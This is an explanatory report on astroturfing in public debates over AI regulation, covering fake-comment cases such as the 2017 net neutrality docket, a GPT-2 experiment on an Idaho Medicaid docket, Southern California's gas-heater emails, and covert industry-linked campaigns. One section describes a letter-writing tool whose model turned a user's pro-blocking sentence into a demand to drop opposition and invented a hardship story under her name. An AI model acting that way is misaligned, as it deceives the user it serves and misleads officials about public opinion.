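# AI-generated astroturfing in the debate over AI regulation

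## What counts as astroturfing in the debate over AI rules?

Astroturfing is organised advocacy disguised as the spontaneous views of independent people. The name plays on AstroTurf, an American brand of artificial grass, and "grassroots", meaning politics that starts with ordinary citizens. Governments in North America, Europe and elsewhere are deciding what rules the makers of artificial intelligence should follow, and many of them ask for public comments first. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write extra comments for anyone who wants them. Some of the companies that sell these models would also be subject to the rules.

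*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "astroturfing" to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas who in 1985 received many letters against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol and dismissed them as "generated mail". The story may be embellished, and it doesn't make clear whether the drinks lobby wrote and posted every letter itself or drafted letters that real voters then signed and sent.

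Scholars have never agreed on which of those acts the word covers. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019), a study of a covert campaign by South Korea's intelligence service, applies it only to centrally coordinated campaigns whose participants pose as ordinary citizens acting on their own. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, applies it to recruiting people to send form letters that give a false appearance of grassroots support. Read loosely, that would include a union that emails its members a template, which seems too broad. Alloing and colleagues suggest two tests, either of which a campaign can fail by itself: whether the people who appear to be speaking are real, and whether the organisation behind them is open about its role.

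According to *Desinformación y manipulación de la opinión pública*, a review of 28 studies by García-Estévez, Ballesteros-Aguayo and Colussi (2025), astroturfing is deceptive because it creates a false impression of independent support, whether or not the message is accurate.

### Four kinds of comment

A consultation is any formal invitation by a public body for views on a policy, and the docket is the official file of the proceeding, including the comments. People who complain about "fake comments" in a docket tend to conflate four things that deserve different reactions.

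In a mass comment campaign, many people submit identical or similar comments because an organisation asked them to. If the people are real and agreed to it, the campaign is legitimate. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, in *Public Pressure*, matched millions of comments on US draft rules from 2005 to 2020 to the groups behind them. Just 100 organisations had mobilised over 80 percent of the comments. Most of these organisations were public-interest groups, and astroturf campaigns were rare. These findings are a useful baseline, but the data end before most people could use a language model to write comments.

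An AI-assisted comment comes from a real person who used a model to draft or polish their own view. *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, from the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a likely example. The institute took a satellite company's filing to the FCC, the US communications regulator, and ran it through software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. The early sections, on matters such as foreign ownership, scored as human, while most of the later, more formulaic ones scored above 50 percent on the AI scale. The institute inferred that lawyers wrote the core themselves and left the routine argument to a model, which is plausible but still a guess based on the scores.

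An AI-generated comment is one worded mainly by a model, whoever submits it. Someone who types a one-line instruction, reads the result, agrees with it and files it under their own name has submitted an AI-generated comment with consent. Little in US law forbids this. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early months, points out that the governing statute requires only that the commenter be a "person", no matter who or what drafted the comment. But the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, thought in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that the statute's phrase "interested persons" might cause difficulty for comments when the substance, not just the phrasing, came from software.

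A malattributed comment carries the name of someone who did not write or approve it, or who does not exist. It can be produced without a language model. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known case, the 2017 US proceeding on net neutrality, where New York's attorney general counted 9.3 million comments under false identities. The nearest equivalent on social media is the sockpuppet, an account with an invented identity run by someone who hides their own. Such deceptions are usually called an influence operation when a state, a company or a hired firm coordinates them to shape public opinion.

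### Who wrote it, who is speaking, who paid

These cases differ in three ways: who wrote the text, who is said to be speaking and whether that person agreed, and who paid. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others.

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make AI developers report serious accidents. It receives a letter from Ruth Olander, who owns a print shop with six employees and fears that the bill will raise the price of the software she uses for quotes. The same letter could have any of these histories:

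| What happened | Who wrote the text? | Who is said to be speaking? | Who paid? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olander types out her complaint and a chatbot tidies it | Olander, with a model's help | Olander, who agreed | Nobody | AI-assisted comment |
| A trade association openly offers its members model-written letters; Olander reads hers and sends it | A model | Olander, who agreed | The association, openly | AI-generated comment in a legitimate mass comment campaign |
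| A chip maker secretly funds a "small business alliance", whose copywriter drafts the letter; Olander signs | A human | Olander, who agreed | The chip maker, covertly | Astroturfing without AI |
| A lobbying firm has a model write the letter and files it under Olander's name without asking her | A model | Olander, who knows nothing of it | The firm's client, covertly | Astroturfing with a malattributed, AI-generated comment |
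| A lone opponent of the bill invents Olander and forty neighbours | A model | Nobody real | Nobody | Astroturfing with malattributed, AI-generated comments and no sponsor |

The secretly funded alliance is the difficult case. A detector should pass the letter, Olander would confirm it by phone, and she may believe every word. It is still astroturfing, because the legislator takes it for a shopkeeper's unprompted worry and cannot see the chip maker behind it. A detector might well flag the trade association's letter, even though that letter deceives nobody. The Technology Policy Institute's post is also machine-written but harmless, because it discloses at the start that Claude wrote all of it from a researcher's prompts.

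Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Detectors assess only the text, and they make mistakes. Confirming who is speaking usually requires finding the person and asking. Money is often the hardest to trace. A super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, must report its donors, but an ordinary contract between a company and a public relations firm may leave no public record. A missing name does not prove fraud, since US law protects much anonymous speech.

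### Where the debate can be reached

The most formal channel is US notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which a federal agency proposes a binding rule and must take written comments before finishing it. In a request for information, which is less formal, the agency asks questions before proposing anything. The White House science office used one to ask which existing federal rules needlessly hinder AI. EPIC, a privacy group, rejected the premise in an ordinary signed reply, *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*. In the summer of 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, took comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law overrides some state AI laws, including Colorado's.

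AI dockets can be quite small. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 of them across ten federal agencies, an average of fewer than 350 per docket. The net neutrality docket received more than twenty million. A few hundred comments from invented citizens would have been hard to notice there, but they could double the size of an average AI docket.

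Other governments also consult the public. Canada's October 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy drew more than 11,300 responses, according to the Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. The European Commission collects feedback on draft laws through an online portal, and British ministries publish consultation papers and invite replies. British courts expect a public body that consults to consider the replies conscientiously, which again means weighing their content rather than counting them.

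Astroturfing can also occur in channels that have no docket. Legislators read letters and emails to learn what their constituents think, and the Brennan Center lists this correspondence and agency comments as two vulnerable ways of learning what citizens want. Social media and discussion forums shape legislators' and journalists' impressions of public opinion, and news sites can too, including AI-written ones such as Acutus.

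### What a comment does in US law

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, an agency publishes its proposal and its reasons, takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, and then issues a final rule with an explanation that responds to the major criticisms. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) says that the process is not like a ballot and that an agency may not base its rule on how many comments support or oppose it. The government's *Commenter's Checklist* says that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters.

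An agency must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). According to a guide to writing adverse comments by the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), the agency has to address each distinct argument, but it need not reply to each letter or give an argument extra weight because many people made it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to an objection raised in the comments. Protect Democracy's *What Makes an Effective Public Comment* (2025) advises commenters to be specific and substantive because such comments are more likely to require a response.

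But an agency can respond to comments without changing its rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies also have no comparable duty to respond to comments on a request for information, because there is no rule yet for a court to review.

All this makes the legal process fairly resistant to large numbers of identical complaints, but less so to a single fabricated comment with plausible data, which an agency has to take seriously until someone checks the data.

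### Why volume still matters

People pay to inflate public support because they expect it to affect policy. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when advocacy groups mobilised public pressure, and that coalitions with more legislators on their side were more successful. There was little evidence that the pressure campaigns directly improved a coalition's chances. Legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public-interest groups ran most of the campaigns. A business coalition that could fake public pressure could, in theory, have both legislators' backing and the appearance of popular support.

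Elected politicians have also recently gained more control over the agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Officials whom a president can dismiss seem likely to pay more attention to what looks popular, though nobody has yet measured whether they do.

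Local bodies can be even more exposed. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas appliances after receiving about 20,000 emails. Planning Magazine reports that journalists, advocates and officials later concluded that an AI platform may have helped generate the emails, and that many people believe they affected the result. The two-vote margin makes this plausible, but it would be very hard to prove.

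Large numbers of comments also delay rules, which benefits anyone who prefers the status quo. Caputo gives the example of a US limit on fine-particle pollution, where changing a single number took three years and required processing 700,000 comments. Vote-counting could also return by accident if language models draft the rules. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, tested models in this role and found that the number of comments on a side affected their drafts too much, though newer models may do better.

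Some people think the official indifference to numbers is a mistake. In an essay for the Center for Progressive Reform, a law scholar argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. The democratic case for that is decent, but the more weight agencies give these expressions, the greater the reward for faking them.

### What language models change

Bentsen could recognise generated mail, presumably because so much of it was alike, and investigators relied on the same clue for decades. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) observed that copied and pasted text often exposed influence operations. They forecast that language models would remove this clue by producing new wording each time. They also expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, including firms for hire, and to make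 personalised messages affordable. The warning came partly from inside the industry, since two of the six researchers were affiliated with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, one of them as a contractor.

Dockets have the same weakness. Agencies use software that groups similar comments, so staff can read a form letter once instead of fifty thousand times. If a campaign asks a model for fifty thousand versions, each with its own town, trade and grievance, the software can't group them, and staff are left with what look like fifty thousand individual submissions. The Brookings essay describes how little effort the text takes. When asked for several paragraphs against a Labor Department proposal, ChatGPT produced something comparable to a typical campaign letter, then reversed its position after one more request.

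Honest organisers can keep using form letters because they have nothing to hide, so the copied comments that are easy to spot may increasingly come from legitimate campaigns. The Brookings paper warns that officials who cannot tell valid comments from malicious ones may start to discount them all, which would most hurt people who wrote their own.

### Who has a motive

AI developers have the most obvious motive for astroturfing. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, told a House committee that Congress was under pressure to override state AI laws and grant developers broad immunity. The group opposes both measures, but its account of the stakes is fair, since either would spare the companies considerable cost and risk. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), who regard the industry's hold on regulation as an emergency, found that the most common justifications for that hold were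 that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. An astroturfing campaign could attribute any of these arguments to an invented shopkeeper.

Chip makers want freedom to export and customers who can keep building. Investors in both kinds of company stand to gain or lose money from the same rules. A rival state might want stricter rules abroad to slow a competitor, or might just want Americans to quarrel. Advocacy groups on every side have motives too, because a group that wants tough safety rules gains as much from looking popular as one that wants none. A motive is a reason to check the evidence, but it isn't evidence of astroturfing. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies were using AI dockets to swamp regulators with information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters.

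An AI developer differs from other campaigners because it owns the writing tool. It can produce any amount of advocacy for little more than the cost of running its own model. It may also hold records of what its customers asked the model to write, which makes it one of the few parties able to detect other people's campaigns. The company decides which of its findings to make public. Outsiders can still investigate, as journalists and advocates did in Southern California, but usually without those records.

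## How have public comment periods been faked before?

The best-documented cases of faked public comment concerned internet providers, health insurance, vapes, energy policy and gas heaters, not AI rules, and the oldest of them were faked without a language model. They are still the closest precedents for a fake campaign on an AI bill, partly because investigators learned how some of them were run.

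### Net neutrality, 2017

Obama-era net neutrality rules required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, barring them from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal the rules and received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York attorney general's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021).

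Both sides had fake comments, made in different ways. Broadband for America, an industry group that wanted repeal, hired outside firms to produce public support for it. The firms were lead generators, which collect people's names and contact details, usually through online offers, and sell them to marketers. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* says the industry effort led to over 8.5 million fake comments, nearly 40 percent of the docket, under the names and addresses of real people who had not consented. Lead generators could run a mass comment campaign with consent by showing people an advertisement, asking whether they favour repeal, and filing comments only for those who agree. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021), a digest from New York's society of accountants, reports that the group spent $4.2 million on the outside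 firms, or about fifty cents per fake comment.

On the other side, a 19-year-old college student filed 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and an unknown source filed another 1.6 million. HuffPost reports that both used software to make up the names and addresses. Their comments total 9.3 million, the same as the "false identities" figure often quoted for the whole docket. That figure therefore seems to cover only invented people and to leave out the 8.5 million comments filed in stolen names. Together, the two groups total 17.8 million, which matches the attorney general's "nearly 18 million". The fakes were split fairly evenly between the two sides, and without them only about 4 million comments remain.

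*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* lists obvious warning signs. Only about 6 percent of the comments were unique, and some texts appeared hundreds of thousands of times. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. About a third of the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains, and one FCC commissioner said that around half a million came from Russia.

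Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. Duplicate comments may be honest form letters, and an organisation that collected its signatures properly may upload them all at once. Disposable email addresses are stronger evidence of fakery, and a real person's denial that they wrote a comment is stronger still.

Some of the fake comments were not exact copies. In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao identified about 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal that a mail-merge program seemed to have assembled from a single template, picking one of several synonyms for each phrase. The wording varied from comment to comment, but Kao's software could group them by their shared structure. The aim was to make mass-produced comments look individually written, which language models now do much better.

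BuzzFeed News investigated the fake comments in 2019, and the attorney general reported similar findings in 2021, long after the FCC had repealed the rules. Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud and did not find that they had broken New York law, but it said their conduct "raises serious concerns", according to Law&Crime.

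The money came from the industry, but forgery was proven only against the contractors. This makes such campaigns harder to deter, because a client can pay for a large number of comments, ask few questions about where they come from, and benefit while avoiding much of the liability.

The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, since the commission had proposed the repeal itself. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* argued in 2022 that such comments were not a crisis for US regulation and found no evidence of widespread substantive harm. But its interviews with agency staff took place in 2020, when a person still needed some time to produce a convincing original comment.

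### Idaho's Medicaid plan, 2019

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, used a language model to fake public comments on a state proposal. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to impose work requirements on some recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the government had invited comments. Weiss further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comments that people had sent about similar proposals in other states. Over four days his program submitted 1,001 of the model's comments through the official website. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 the proposal received.

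The website accepted the comments as ordinary submissions. Many raised relevant points, such as the effect on coverage, the cost to the government and the paperwork for recipients, and some described invented personal experiences. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments so that they would not affect the decision.

He also tested whether human readers could have caught them, and reported the results in the journal *Technology Science*. He recruited 108 people online, trained them on fairly obvious examples of human and machine text, and then showed them comments from the docket. They classified the machine-written ones correctly 49.63 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Agency staff might do better because they could notice a strange claim about a programme they run, but they also have less time per comment than someone taking a test.

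Weiss needed training data and some programming skill to get short, relevant comments out of GPT-2, a weak model whose text often drifted off topic after a few paragraphs. Any current chatbot will write better comments on request. Submitting them was already easy in 2019, and the process has hardly changed since.

### British vapes, 2023

The next large case came almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but the fake responses contained no writing. In October 2023 the British government opened an eight-week consultation on phasing out tobacco sales to younger generations and curbing youth vaping, including by restricting disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the government's official reply, classes 90,835 of them as the work of automated programs. That left 27,921 for officials to analyse, from 896 organisations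 and 27,025 individuals.

The online form had tick-box questions and 27 optional boxes for written comments. The bots left all the comment boxes empty. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained the details through a freedom of information request and published them in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on their paper, 90,833 of the flagged responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media.

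Without the bots, 79.6 percent of respondents supported the restrictions. Maani and Gilmore calculate that counting the bot responses would have made it appear that 81.3 percent opposed them.

Officials caught the bots because the data did not match the path a person would take through the form when filling it in by hand. Many responses were also duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of IP addresses, which identify internet connections. The government threw them out and went ahead with its plan for a ban.

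Nobody outside the government has been able to check this classification. The health department refused the researchers' first request because of the cost, and a narrower one under the exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It finally released only the answers, without the technical data. The official account is convincing on automation, since 90,000 people would hardly all have answered the same three questions and skipped everything else. But it is less convincing on whether real people were behind the responses. If a vape seller had advertised a "save disposables" button on social media, and a program had submitted a response with three boxes ticked for everyone who pressed it, the answers would look much the same and would also come from a few addresses at high speed. The department may well have ruled this out, since it holds the data that could do so and calls the responses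 fraudulent, but the public evidence is not enough to rule it out.

Maani and Gilmore write that they cannot establish the source, intent or commercial sponsor, though they think the scale and one-sidedness suggest a coordinated campaign consistent with the tobacco industry's record. They cite as precedent an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, where 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. The campaigns sought volume, but a campaign response can come from a real person who agreed to send it. The vaping consultation asked everyone to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents did. It did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry, which had the more obvious interest in disposable vapes.

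The press blamed AI. Bowthorpe (2026) told doctors in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* that artificial intelligence had created more than three-quarters of the responses. Nothing in the government's account supports this. A short script can tick three boxes 90,000 times, and such scripts existed long before language models. Technically, the case is closer to that of the net neutrality student than to anything involving ChatGPT.

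The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the case as the first documented evidence of its kind in a formal public health consultation. That seems fair if Weiss's thousand comments don't count as "large-scale". But the government had published the basic figures by February 2024, more than two years before the paper, and few people seem to have noticed.

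### Japan's energy plan, 2025

When Japan's industry ministry sought public comments on the national energy plan, 46 people submitted 3,940 opinions, an average of about 86 each. The ministry suspected that they had used AI.

The suspicion is reasonable, but volume alone can't confirm it, because a determined person can write 86 short opinions in a few weeks, or write five and vary them. It also isn't clear that any of the people were fake. If the 46 are real and hold these views, the harm is that their repeated submissions make them look like thousands. Some paid services now automate this kind of repetition. Planning Magazine mentions a British one that takes a person's objection to housing development and automatically sends it to every project under review. If the people are real, counting them instead of their opinions would remove most of the problem.

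### Southern California's gas heaters, 2025

The most contested case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its board voted 7–5 to reject two rules limiting gas furnaces and water heaters after the agency received more than 20,000 emails. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, published by the clean-energy news site Canary Media, that the rules would have pushed manufacturers to sell more electric heat pumps, up to 90 percent of heater sales by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. Residents could still have bought gas heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

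The Los Angeles Times used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. GovTech republished the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, where he said CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". In the same article, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. That implies at most one message for every 25 people contacted. A list of people who have joined campaigns before could plausibly yield that many messages, but outsiders have no way to check it.

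Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid or how much. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas, a gas utility that publicly opposed the rules. These connections are a good reason to ask about Sempra, but they don't establish that Sempra or SoCalGas paid for the emails.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker than the GovTech headline suggests. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger, who has an obvious interest in the matter, later told the newspaper and Canary Media that CiviClick had not used AI on this campaign. He confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Canary Media he was "highly skeptical" of the denial, but he also has an interest, because the environmental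 group supported the rules. The agency examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and found them suspect, according to Planning Magazine, but it did not conclude that AI had written them.

Agency staff noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. They also noticed that several messages that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address. The shared address could have an innocent explanation, because a platform may send all its users' messages from its own account. The thank-you email is more suspicious because apparently nobody who knew anything about the rule read it before it was sent, though a careless copywriter can make that mistake as easily as a language model can.

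CiviClick had also drawn complaints in North Carolina over emails supporting a gas pipeline. Takemura cites a 2025 E&E News report that two county commissioners had replied to emails that appeared to be from constituents, then heard that the constituents hadn't sent them.

### What five replies can prove

Staff at the air district contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails to ask whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

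Three forgeries in a sample of five are not enough to conclude that 60 percent of the 20,000 emails, or 12,000, were forged. Even if the five had been drawn at random from all the senders, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 emails.

The five chose to reply, so they were not a random sample. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has a much stronger reason to answer than someone asked to confirm an old email. The table shows how often each group would have had to reply to produce the agency's result, assuming the 172 were typical of the whole batch.

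| If this share of the emails was unauthorised | Unauthorised names among the 172 | Reply rate needed for three denials | Genuine senders among the 172 | Reply rate needed for two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 9 | 1 in 3 | about 163 | 1 in 82 |
| 20 percent | about 34 | 1 in 11 | about 138 | 1 in 69 |
| 60 percent | about 103 | 1 in 34 | about 69 | 1 in 34 |
| 95 percent | about 163 | 1 in 54 | about 9 | 1 in 4 |

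The 5 percent row requires impersonated people to be angry enough to answer fairly often, which is plausible. The 95 percent row requires genuine senders to be more likely to answer than impersonated people. That seems less likely, but it could happen if the contact details for the forged names were out of date and the agency's question never reached the victims. The check can't distinguish between these possibilities.

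A bigger survey would help, but the answers would still come only from people who chose to reply. To estimate the share within five percentage points, the agency would need about 380 replies, which would mean contacting around 13,000 of the senders at the reply rate it got. The agency would learn far more by phoning or visiting a few hundred people and following up until nearly all had responded.

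The denials may also be mistaken, since a person could have clicked a button in an email months earlier and forgotten it. Still, three denials out of five replies are enough to justify an investigation. Rainbow Yeung, the agency's spokesperson, correctly said that the replies did not allow "a definitive conclusion regarding the authenticity of the entire batch".

It is equally hard to say how much the emails affected the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced it. But Klink also claimed the support of almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Directors who opposed the rules gave cost as their reason. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, they put the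 cost at $7 billion and credited the victory to more than 250 people who had spoken out against the measure. The Los Angeles Times counted about 250 participants at the meeting, including supporters of the rules, so the directors seem to have slightly overstated the number of real people who spoke against the rules.

The board then voted 7–4 to consider weaker options for the rules, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, and state lawmakers made a similar request to Bonta in March 2026. Neither office had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

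### The Bay Area and Speak4

Further north, the Bay Area Air District was also weighing limits on air pollution, and its board members received emails opposing the limits through Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Chronicle contacted people whose names were on the emails and confirmed that at least ten were sent without the named person's consent.

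Ten denials are stronger evidence than three that something went wrong, but neither number shows how common the problem was unless we also know how many people the reporters reached and how many of them stood by their emails. No one has shown that AI composed the messages, either. Nearly all software companies advertise an AI feature, and form letters sent in other people's names would have led to the same ten denials.

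More is known about who organised this campaign than about who organised the one in Southern California. The emails came from a campaign by the Common Sense Coalition, set up by a business association called the Bay Area Council. The Sierra Club (2026), which is campaigning for the rules, says the council's members include Chevron, Phillips 66 and the Western States Petroleum Association. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), published by the climate news outlet DeSmog in October 2026, reported that Chevron had given the group $150,000. By then regulators had recommended delaying the rules, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the group had claimed victory.

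An oil company paying a business coalition to oppose a rule is ordinary lobbying. The serious problem is that the campaign involved ten people who never agreed to take part, though Chevron's payment doesn't show that the company knew this. The broadband companies were in much the same position in 2021.

### The letter that changed sides, 2026

Groups using the newest method do ask for the person's consent, in a way. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities began texting Californians about Paramount's attempt to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which Bonta and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to block. The group warned that Paramount might leave California and take thousands of jobs with it unless Bonta settled, and offered on its website to help people write to him.

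Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposes the merger, tried the site and described the result in Antell (2026), *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition'*. The site suggested that she recount a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. Instead she typed a single sentence thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. Moments later she received a letter, ready to send, with her name, email address and ZIP code at the bottom. It included a memory she hadn't written, about a time when finding steady work had felt impossible, and a demand she hadn't made, that Bonta "drop your opposition" to the deal.

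This is a single trial by an opponent of the merger who was apparently trying to make the tool fail. But she published screenshots, and her sentence was so clear that the failure is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Most likely, the tool had instructions to argue for the merger whatever the visitor typed. An ordinary visitor who came to the site because of the text message would probably have agreed with the conclusion and not noticed that it was fixed in advance.

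Tanner Kelly, a registered lobbyist, co-founded the group and founded Influent, the company whose software writes the letters. He calls them "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. Users can review a letter before sending it. His description is fair if someone types a true story and the model tidies it, but it doesn't fit Antell's letter, for which the model supplied the story, the opinion and all the text.

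Kelly says the campaign is independent of Paramount but declined to say who pays for it. Warner Bros. Discovery has denied funding the texts, and Paramount had not commented when Antell wrote. The group started in June 2026, and its website lists no founders, board members or funders.

Antell argues that this campaign is more advanced than those of 2017 because it recruits real people and invents their reasoning, rather than faking the people themselves. The difference matters to anyone trying to check a letter afterwards.

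### From copied text to unique text

Repeated text exposed much of the net neutrality fraud. Even the comments Kao found, which varied a template by swapping synonyms, followed a pattern that software could detect. In 2019, Weiss showed that a language model could write comments without a template. Influent now offers a service that does this, asking each visitor for a personal hardship and building a letter around it.

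The change is real but smaller than the headlines suggest. The British bots did not write any text. CiviClick denies using AI in Los Angeles, and nobody has published proof that it did. The same is true of Speak4 in the Bay Area. Only Weiss's experiment and the merger tool clearly involved text written by a language model, and in both cases the people responsible said so.

The hardest part of a public comment to fake is still the signer's identity. A model can write the text for almost nothing, but each comment needs a name. The broadband campaign used real people's names without their permission, and the student used software to invent names. Both methods leave evidence. Real people can deny having written the comments, as at least thirteen Californians now have, and invented people tend to have addresses where nobody by that name lives.

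The merger tool leaves neither clue. If Antell had pressed send, an official who phoned to check would have reached a real person who had sent the letter.

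## What covert campaigns have promoted the AI industry's side?

Covert campaigns about AI rules themselves started to come to light in January 2026. They used a news site, anonymous accounts and paid influencers to target legislators, policy experts and advocates of stricter rules. Nobody has shown that any of them submitted comments to a docket.

Most of the public evidence comes from The Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies and publishes its investigations on Model Republic. The group has an interest in finding misconduct. Tyler Johnston, who wrote several of the reports, also says that an anonymous account with ties to the industry's political network has attacked him personally. But the reports include screenshots, archived links and website code, so other people can check much of the work.

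### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Several of the findings involve Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants rapid AI development and light regulation, or its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI. Leading the Future and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. All $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter of that year came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and the firm's two founders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also given $25 million, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist critical of the industry.

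The people who run these groups have worked together before. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traced many of them to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm, now runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, a former aide to leading Democrats who is also a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was a vice president at Targeted Victory, and the nonprofit's legal president was a managing director there. Political consultants often hire former colleagues, so the overlap isn't suspicious by itself.

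Much of what the super PAC does is public. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. An affiliated committee reported spending $118,350 against him in one week. Build American AI is harder to follow because federal election law does not require nonprofits of its type to publish their donors. Public First Action, a group on the other side of the debate, does not have to publish its donors either, though Anthropic, which makes Claude, has disclosed giving it $20 million.

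Build American AI has also boasted of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, whom it found through extensive paid advertising. If these supporters are real and knew what they were signing, only the word "grassroots" is misleading.

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to either group. In a June 2026 policy statement, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had given money to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that the company did not direct the super PAC or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

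Critics have some reasons to doubt OpenAI's denial. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, helped set up the super PAC Leading the Future, though he says he is not involved in its daily operations and has given it no feedback since the launch. Obsolete reports that Leamer called OpenAI a funder in a June text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI again denied being one. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

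Leamer's message is the best evidence against OpenAI's denial, but he may have been speaking as loosely as those congressional offices do. Nobody has published a record of a payment from the company. OpenAI's president funds the super PAC, and the company's chief lobbyist helped create it, but the common shorthand "OpenAI's super PAC" implies corporate control that nobody has proved.

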